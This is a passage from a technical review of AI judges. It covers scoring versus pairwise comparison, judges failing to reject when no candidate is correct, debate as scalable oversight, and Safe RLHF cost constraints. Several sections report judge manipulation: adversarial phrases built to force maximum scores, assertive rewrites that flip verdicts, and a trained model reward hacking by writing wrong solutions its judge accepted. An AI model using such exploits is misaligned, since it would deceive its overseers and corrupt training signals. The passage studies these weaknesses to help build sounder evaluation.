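Both formats improve at the same rate as n grows, so collecting more judgments doesn't change which is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise concludes that the choice depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgments. However, the bounds are very loose. The theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if σ_c² is at least 80 times σ_o², and for scores only if σ_c² is a tiny fraction of σ_o². For the large range in between, Shah and colleagues suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

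The theorem fixes the free constant by assuming that the qualities add up to zero, so it can't be used to determine how many items are good enough.

### Small models as judges

The early evidence on small AI judges strongly favoured comparing. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) asked open models to judge 16 summaries of each of 100 passages and checked the results against human ratings. The table shows the rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A plain score is the number from 1 to 10 that the model writes. A weighted score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

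| Judge (parameters) | Plain score | Weighted score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 (770 million) | −2 | 14 | 28 |
| FlanT5 (3 billion) | 13 | 18 | 44 |
| FlanT5 (11 billion) | 5 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 7 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 7 | 35 | 39 |

Plain scores were close to useless, while comparisons gave a reasonable order. But weighted scores did much better than plain ones, and for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 they matched comparisons. So the small models had more information about quality than their written scores reflected. The weighted scores also used more detailed instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. The smallest model tested, with 220 million parameters, did badly in every format.

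Comparisons also had the advantage of many more judgments in this experiment. Liusie and colleagues compared every pair of summaries in both orders, which took 240 judgments per passage, against 16 for scoring. Each summary was therefore in 30 comparisons but had only one score. Averaging that many verdicts removes a lot of noise, even if each one is unreliable. On individual pairs that people had rated differently, the comparisons were right roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

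Comparing each pair in both orders also reduced the effect of position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. One FlanT5 model chose the first summary in only 13% to 26% of its comparisons. If this judge had compared each pair only once, many results would have depended on which summary came first.

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, found a smaller advantage in search. They asked models which of two passages was more relevant to a query, again in both orders, and treated contradictory answers as a tie. Each query had 100 passages to rank, and scores out of 100 measured how well a model chose and ordered the top ten. A 20-billion-parameter model scored 72.4 and 70.7 on two test sets when it compared passages, and 64.6 and 65.4 when it judged each passage separately. GPT-4, which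 ranked passages in lists, scored 75.6 and 70.6.

Qin and colleagues explain that separate judgments must be calibrated before they can be sorted. If a model gives one passage a 70% chance of being relevant and another 60%, the two figures have to mean the same thing for the order to be right. Comparing the two passages directly avoids this requirement.

Comparing every pair took 9,900 model calls per query, while judging the passages separately took 100. Making ten passes through the list and swapping neighbouring passages took at most about 2,000 calls and did about as well as comparing every pair. So comparing takes less effort for people, but producing a full ranking by comparisons usually takes an AI judge more computing than separate judgments.

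### Newer tests of small judges

Some more recent small models have also struggled to grade. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, gave judges solutions that reached the right final answer, sometimes through poor reasoning. They treated the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, as correct. When small judges assessed each solution separately, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 52.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 53.9%, hardly better than guessing. Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model, agreed 78.2% of the time.

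The judges then compared each solution with others whose writer had been given the answer. Based on these comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a good solution above a bad one 68% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 73% and Qwen3 4B 78%.

The apparently clear advantage of comparing, at least for the two older models, rests on figures that measure different things. The accuracy of separate judgments depends on where the judge draws the line between good and bad, while the ranking figure does not. If half the solutions were bad, a judge that ranked them perfectly but passed them all would grade only about half correctly. A small judge's poor grading could therefore come from a misplaced threshold rather than an inability to see differences.

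*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) notes that small judges may also apply their threshold inconsistently. Adding comparisons to their training improved their verdicts on individual items by 2.5 points on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. The training also used labelled examples, so the gain doesn't show that comparisons alone can set a threshold.

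A fairer test of the two formats uses the same pairs and the same measure for both. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They had 12 open models of 7 to 141 billion parameters judge counterspeech, which means replies that challenge hateful posts. They converted each model's scores into comparisons, counting equal scores as ties, and checked both formats against the order of experts' scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

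Overall, the results showed no significant difference between the formats. One reason is that many models gave every reply the same score. Four of them, with between 7 and 104 billion parameters, gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 set-ups. A developer using such a judge can get a ranking from it only by asking for comparisons.

When models did vary their scores, scoring often worked better than comparing, even for small models. The table shows how well the models, given no examples, agreed with the experts on the coherence of replies to the same post.

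| Judge | Direct comparison | Order worked out from scores |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The test may favour scoring, because the correct order came from scores and half of the pairs were ties. Even so, the result counts against a general rule that weak judges should compare rather than score. A small judge that gives everything the same score needs comparisons, but one that spreads its scores may not.

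Neither format brought the models' judgments close to the experts'. OLMo 2 32B's comparisons agreed with other models' at an average kappa of 0.39, but with the experts' order at only 0.11. Judges can therefore be fairly consistent with each other because they make the same mistakes. No model beat chance at scoring whether a reply could be posted without editing, the quality closest to a pass or fail, and directly comparing replies to the same post worked no better.

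Larger models can rank texts well by scoring them separately. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with an order based on human comparisons, compared with 0.85 for experts' own scores. A developer with a judge this good at scoring has much less to gain from collecting comparisons.

### Answers that look better than they are

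Comparing can make weak judges less accurate when one answer is deceptively attractive. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models on ordinary pairs and on pairs where one answer looked good but failed to follow the instructions. The table shows how often each model agreed with human judges.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing |
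|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring on ordinary pairs of answers but less accurate on deceptive ones. On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5, the weakest judge, was 16 percentage points less accurate when comparing than when scoring, while GPT-4o was only 2 points less accurate. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared these pairs, choosing the worse answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

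The results for ordinary pairs probably make scoring look weaker than it is. For those pairs, the researchers used the whole-number scores the models wrote, which often tie, but for the deceptive pairs they used weighted scores. GPT-4o is unlikely to be much worse at scoring honest answers than deceptive ones.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 wrong comparisons on the deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the bad answer but chose it anyway. In one case, the instruction was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The judge noted that one headline's pun might be exaggerated, but still preferred that headline to the one people had chosen. The judge could therefore recognize a fault and still give more weight to something else.

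### Distractors and coarse scores

Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily a change of style can alter a verdict. They first recorded which of two answers to an open-ended question each judge preferred. Then a model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

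On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with about 9% of verdicts based on scores from 1 to 7. The figures were almost the same for all three changes of style. A separate test used pairs of answers that differed in style but, as a program confirmed, followed every formatting instruction equally well. Judges could call a tie when comparing these answers, or give both the same score when scoring them.

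| Judge | Comparisons flipped | Score verdicts flipped | Equal pairs called a tie | Equal pairs given equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges hardly ever called a tie, even though the instructions allowed it and the answers were equally good. Size made little difference to how often judges flipped their comparisons. The larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model flipped less often. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the formatting test, so the 3-billion-parameter judges were weak in both senses, because they were small and much less capable than the model they were judging.

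A flip is not always an error, because the judge's original preference may have been wrong, and a more assertive answer to an open-ended question may be better. But the formatting test has an objective standard, and judges comparing answers still favoured style there, even though their instructions covered only formatting.

The low flip rate for scores could mean that scoring makes judges more robust, or merely that their scores are too coarse to register the change. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 5.2 and 5.0, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 to the second. In a comparison, the judge's preference flips to the second answer. If the judge instead scores each answer in whole numbers, both get a 5 before and after the change. The tone shifts its impression by the same amount in both formats, but only the comparison reveals the shift. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never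 flip, but its scores couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. Comparisons and scores both usually identified the better answer when the style was left unchanged. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores remained about as accurate as before.

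A judge with very coarse scores would have failed to separate the answers, so at least some of the robustness is real. But this experiment used the 70- and 72-billion-parameter judges. It doesn't show whether the 3-billion-parameter judges were also robust or just gave most answers the same score. The latter is a serious possibility, given how often small models did so in the counterspeech test.

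The same weakness can distort rankings of models. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed much less.

### Adversarial phrases

Scoring was more vulnerable than comparison in an experiment with a different kind of manipulation. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that would improve a judge's verdict on any text they were attached to. They built each phrase one word at a time, adding whichever word most improved the verdict of a 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 model. They then tested the phrases on other judges, using summaries and dialogue replies.

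The phrases could make Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT give the maximum score regardless of the text's quality. Comparisons were much harder to manipulate, and the effect was small even on FlanT5, the model the researchers had designed the phrases for. A plausible explanation is that a phrase can push a single score to the top of the scale, while in a comparison it also has to outweigh the strengths of the other text. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so the phrase had to work in either position.

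Whether comparing is harder to exploit therefore depends on the kind of exploitation. Comparing protected weak judges better against phrases designed to raise scores, but scoring seemed to protect them better against a change of tone. Tone is probably the more common problem in ordinary use, because models often write confidently without being asked. Phrases that raise scores are more likely to come from a person trying to cheat, or from a model trained for a long time against the same judge.

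A model that has learned such a phrase may add it to every draft. This would have little effect on a comparison between two drafts, because both have the same advantage. But if the judge scores each draft against a threshold, the phrase could make all of them pass, including the ones that recommend an overdose.

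## Can a judge that picks the right answer tell when none is right?

A developer can let a judge reject every candidate by adding "none of these" to its options. This helps only if the judge chooses that option when no candidate is right, and its accuracy at picking the right answer from a list poorly predicts whether it will.

### Jev and the missing answer

In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) found a very large gap between picking the right answer and recognizing that none is right in Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. A developer describes a situation and lists the possible decisions, and Jev returns a probability for each instead of writing text. For example, it might match a $100 payment to one of several invoices. The right invoice may be missing, so TypeSafe AI recommends adding an option such as "none of the above".

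The researchers gave Jev 100 sums of the form a + b − c, each with three candidate answers and a "None" option. In one version of each question, the candidates were the right answer, an answer that was 2 too low and an answer that was 3 too high. In the other version, an answer that was 1 too high replaced the right answer. Jev picked the right answer 99% of the time when it was there, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it was missing.

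In one case the sum was 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, and the candidates were 642, 639 and 644. Jev picked 639, although 642 was closer. But when the researchers asked it a true-or-false question about each number, it rejected all three. It rejected every candidate in 99% of the cases with no right answer, so it could tell that the numbers were wrong.

The table adds a third format, in which Jev answered the same true-or-false questions by choosing between two options labelled "true" and "false". In both true-or-false formats, a case counts as correct only if Jev judged all three numbers correctly.

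| Format | Correct when the right answer is present | Correct when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number or "None" | 99% | 7% |
| Choose the option "true" or "false" for each number | 61% | 27% |
| Give a built-in true-or-false judgment of each number | 97% | 99% |

The requests for the last two rows differed only in the field that set the output type. Judging the numbers one at a time was therefore not enough to fix the problem. Zhong and colleagues had no access to Jev's internal workings, so they could not explain why the output type matters so much.

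### When Jev fails to reject

Jev could use the "None" option correctly. When the researchers supplied the result of the sum, it rejected every list that lacked the right answer. Renaming the option didn't help, since Jev chose "Other" 9% of the time and "None of the above" 6% of the time.

Even with single-digit numbers, Jev failed to reject 44% of the lists that lacked the right answer. In another test, it rejected 66% of such lists when the sum had one operation and 4% when it had two. A judge can also pick the right answer from a list reliably while judging individual answers poorly. With five operations, Jev still picked the right answer 90% of the time, but its true-or-false judgments became unreliable. It got all three right in only 58% of cases with a right answer and 66% of those without.

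Near misses were the hardest to reject. On questions about stock levels, Jev rejected 20% of the lists with no right answer when the wrong numbers were within 5 of the truth, and 88% when they were almost 200 away. On purchase totals, it picked the right answer 94% of the time when there was one, but rejected only 24% of the lists without one. It made no errors on 64 refund-policy problems and 64 eligibility problems, whether or not a right answer was listed. Jev seems to fail only when the question requires a calculation and the wrong answers are close to the right one.

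### A lower bar for rejection

Jev usually gave "None" a higher probability when the right answer was missing than when it was listed, but "None" seldom had the highest probability on the list. If Jev gives 639 a probability of 60% and "None" 5%, it picks 639. Zhong and colleagues changed the rule so that Jev rejects the list whenever the probability of "None" reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise picks the most probable number.

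They chose τ on 20 separate problems, trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The best value for sums was 0.03. On the 100 test problems, using this value raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while correct picks fell only from 99% to 97%. The change required no retraining or further calls to the model.

The new rule lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the right answer is present and raises it by 72 when the right answer is missing, so it increases overall accuracy if more than about 2.7% of lists have no right answer. For purchase totals, correct picks fell from 94% to 86% and correct rejections rose from 24% to 79%, so the threshold is about 13%. That threshold would be lower if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

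The repaired rule still accepted a wrong number in 21% of the arithmetic lists without a right answer, compared with 1% for the built-in true-or-false judgments. The best threshold also varied, from 0.03 for sums to 0.13 for time calculations. To set it, a developer would need labelled examples from the same task, including some in which every candidate is wrong.

The repair also requires the probability of "None" to rise when the right answer is missing. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six video question-answering models gave "none of the above" almost no probability when the right answer was missing. They were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been when the right answer was listed. A lower threshold would help such a model only if the tiny probability of "None" were still higher when the right answer was missing than when it was listed.

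### How general is the failure?

Zhong and colleagues gave the same lists to Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers. It made no mistakes on the sums or the purchase totals, whether or not the right answer was on the list. So the lists were fair, and models that choose from options don't have to fail as Jev did.

Qwen3.5-9B probably worked out each result first and then looked for it among the options. If so, it was in the same position as Jev when the researchers supplied the result. This method works only for questions the judge can answer on its own, and a weak judge often can't answer the problems that a stronger model solves. Qwen3.5-9B's perfect score on simple sums is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would do on those problems.

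The failure also occurs outside arithmetic. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and other decision models on lists with every correct choice removed. The models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random options. The rate was 79% to 88% when the options were the wrong ones supplied with each question in HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset. It was only 7% to 37% on lists from European Court of Human Rights cases.

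Models that reason in writing make this mistake too, though less often than Jev. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option maths questions and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. The last column of the table covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

| Model | Correct with the answer present | Picked a wrong option after its removal | Same, on questions it reliably solved |
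|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 14% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 52% | 46% |

The last two columns are close, so most of these errors came on questions the models could solve. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was among the options, but picked a wrong option 47% of the time when it wasn't. Kim and Jung removed questions where a remaining option might be defensible, though they may have missed some, especially outside mathematics.

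They also told the models the scoring rule, which was 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that rule, a model should answer if it thinks its chance of being right is above 20%. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points raises this threshold from 11% to 33%, but at every penalty GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on about 13% of the questions it reliably solved.

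The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When Kim and Jung gave Gemini 3 Flash the scoring rule without mentioning that every option might be wrong, it picked a wrong option on 31% of the questions it reliably solved, and on 9% when they did mention it. So a developer may gain more by telling a judge that all the candidates could be bad than by telling it that mistakes are heavily penalized.

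### Obedience and "none of the above"

An earlier study, *Wait, that's not an option*, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model failed to detect that no option is right or was just following instructions. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options and told them to reply only with A or B. One question asked for 0 + 0 and offered 1 and 4. A model succeeded if it objected or gave the right answer anyway.

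GPT-4o always chose correctly on the arithmetic questions when one option was right, but never objected when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected either, until the researchers warned it that the answer might not be among the options. It then objected 99% of the time, so it had already been able to tell that both options were wrong. The models were similarly unlikely to object on medical questions, where a wrong choice could hurt someone.

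Training greatly changed how often the models objected, but not in a consistent direction. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected to 99% of the arithmetic questions, while its RLHF version objected to 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B objected to 92% as a base model, 12% after training to follow instructions and 100% after RLHF. People in a parallel experiment also tended to follow the instruction. Góral and colleagues suspect that annotators pass this habit on to models through their preferences.

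Some developers still give judges this kind of instruction. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a standard prompt for comparing two answers that forbids the judge from saying that both answers are good or that neither is.

Adding an explicit "none of the above" option removes the conflict with the instructions, but models choose it too rarely. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on exam questions in which that option replaced the right answer. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models tested, dropped from 91% to 66%. When the option replaced a wrong answer instead, accuracy hardly changed.

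The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a maths problem and detect that it is not among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. This fits Jev's perfect record when it had the result. It also suggests that judges will be worst at rejecting all the candidates in subjects where they have no answer of their own to check against.

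People have similar trouble. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. They also cite research showing that eyewitnesses often pick somebody from a line-up when they should pick nobody.

Training can make a model more likely to reject all the options offered, but part of the change may be a general bias towards rejection. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with and without a right option. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64% to 55% when "none of the above" was offered and another option was right.

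### Judges that approve when in doubt

Answering exam questions is only a stand-in for judging other models' answers. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested judging directly in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They showed judges two solutions to a maths problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both were correct, but had the most trouble with pairs in which both were wrong.

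The judges also tended to prefer solutions written by the better of the two models. When only the weaker model was right, they often picked the correct solution less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues think more capable models write more convincingly, which would make their wrong answers harder to reject.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, estimated how lenient judges are when they don't know. The judges marked answers to trivia questions and could see the correct answers. In the researchers' simple model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it is in doubt, and approves the answer with probability P₊. The chance that it approves a wrong answer is then

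(1 − P_c) × P₊.

The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 99% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 87% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 82% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 82% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 69% | 9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 68% | 19% | 6% |

Most judges approved answers when in doubt. Thakur and colleagues conclude that small judges were the most lenient, but the table only partly supports this. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are equally likely to approve an answer when in doubt (they have the same P₊), so the 8B model approves more wrong answers because it is in doubt more often. JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for judging, usually rejects answers when in doubt.

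A judge can rank models well and still approve many wrong answers. Mistral 7B ranked nine models in an order that had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, but by this estimate it approved about a quarter of the wrong answers.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

Models often explain their answers, and these explanations can make judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. They kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation.

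On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 30% when they saw an ordinary justification. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary justifications, so judges can be misled without manipulation. If a judge's verdicts on two wrong answers were independent, adding ordinary justifications would reduce its chance of rejecting both from about 18% to 9%.

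The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23% to 13%. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) from its strictness (c):

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. On average, explanations lowered the judges' strictness by about 0.4 and had no clear effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, because the extra right answers the judges accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the damage. A developer who looked only at rankings might miss it too, because a boost shared by all the answers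 mostly cancels in a comparison, as with the phrases that raise scores.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers with persuasive explanations by about a quarter on average. It helped some judges a lot, but one rejected slightly fewer.

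### Debates in which one answer is always right

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, who decides between them. In most of the main experiments, one debater always defends the right answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One model argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. With debate, AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

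These results show that debate helps a judge choose between answers, but they put no bound on the false acceptance rate when both answers are wrong. If the judge must pick one, that rate is 100%, however good the debate.

The guarantee also lets the judge reason by elimination. If one debater proves that 900 mg of the painkiller is an overdose, a judge who knows that one of the two answers is right can conclude that 300 mg is safe. In the dosage example, this conclusion is wrong even though the debater said nothing false.

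Asking judges how confident they are would catch only some of the cases where no answer is right. Khan and colleagues found that human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better in debates than when a single model argued for one answer. But one of the two answers was always right, and the judges' confidence was about which one. If both answers were wrong, a judge might be unsure when they were equally well defended, but very confident when one was much easier to attack.

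In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, and paired each correct answer with a random wrong one. They also tried "open debate", in which the first debater defends the answer it believes and its opponent defends the other. Judges caught the first debater's mistakes much more often in this format than when it argued alone. However, whenever the first debater was wrong, its opponent was defending the correct answer. If both answers had been wrong, the opponent could only have defended another wrong answer.

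Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they choose the same one. Both debaters could then be wrong, but one of the judge's two options would still be correct. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on Kenton and colleagues' study, and its judge also had to decide which side was correct.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also guaranteed that one answer was right, since each debate was between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The initial accuracy was below chance partly because about half the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%,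 while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. This is good evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs, but the judges never had to decide whether both statements were false.

Researchers could test this by replacing the correct answer with a second wrong one in some debates and letting the judge choose "neither". They would also need to report results separately for debates with and without a correct answer, as Zhong and colleagues did for Jev. If debates without a correct answer were rare, a judge that never chose "neither" could still have high overall accuracy.

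### Debates about a single answer

Other designs ask the judge whether a particular answer is correct. Either "yes" or "no" is always the right verdict, even if the system has produced only wrong answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. If the critic endorses a wrong solution, both debaters are wrong, but the judge can still reject it. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

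In three of the five model pairs, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without much change in how often it rejected correct ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added little.

The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs, one of which included Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge in the study. The critics in these pairs were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less of the work themselves when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share with signs of independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, it is hard to know how far the pattern extends, but a critic clearly can't be relied on to help every weak judge.

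In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to train a model that both wrote solutions to maths problems and, as the critic, argued that a solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct, and its verdicts served as the reward.

When the researchers trained the model without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an automatic check against the known answers replaced the judge.

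The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. This meant the judge was rejecting correct solutions along with wrong ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

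## How can comparison be combined with an acceptability check?

A judge's ability to reject a bad answer is useful only if the system collects that judgment and uses it. Developers have added an absolute judgment in five places: the labels on the training data, the reward, the choice of pairs to train on, the set of candidates, and the way they calculate a judge's scores. Most of these designs keep the comparison, because it can rank two answers that both pass or both fail.

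### Safety labels on compared answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons with absolute safety labels. As in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe and compared the answers in each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. They trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.

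For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l)).

C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are small when harmful answers have costs well above zero and harmless answers well below zero. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero.

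The table applies the formula to the two dosage answers, both labelled harmful. The gap between their costs is the same in all three rows, so the comparison term is also the same.

| Costs (300 mg, 900 mg) | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the two labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| −3, −2 | 0.31 | 5.18 | 5.49 |

The labels therefore fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Zero now marks the annotators' boundary between safe and harmful, which is only as accurate as their knowledge. If they don't know the drug's limit and label the 300 mg answer safe, training will push its cost below zero.

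The comparisons were still useful. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less. A likely reason is that a classifier doesn't have to separate slightly harmful answers from very harmful ones, so it gives the model less guidance. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

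### Why a safe average is not enough

Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer a model might write, a difficulty that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also points out. They therefore replaced it with a limit on the average,

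(average cost) + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin. During training, the model loses λ points of reward for each point of average cost. The weight λ rises while the average is too high and falls once the model meets the limit.

A model can meet this limit and still give many harmful answers. Suppose nine in ten of its answers are harmless, with a cost of −2, and the rest are harmful, with a cost of 5. The average is −1.3, which meets the limit even with a margin of 1. If the model made its harmless answers more cautious, lowering their cost to −3, the average would fall to −2.2 without any change to the harmful ones.

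Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. On their test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as an adjustable λ did.

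The 2.45% figure comes from people checking individual answers, so it is much better evidence of safety than the average cost. The cost model's classifications of answers as safe or harmful were less reliable. They matched the labels 96% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after the researchers added prompts from deliberate attacks on the language model. At 85%, the cost model puts about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero.

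### Successors to Safe RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons raise the cost of the least safe one, and Pandit and colleagues say this can push it above zero.

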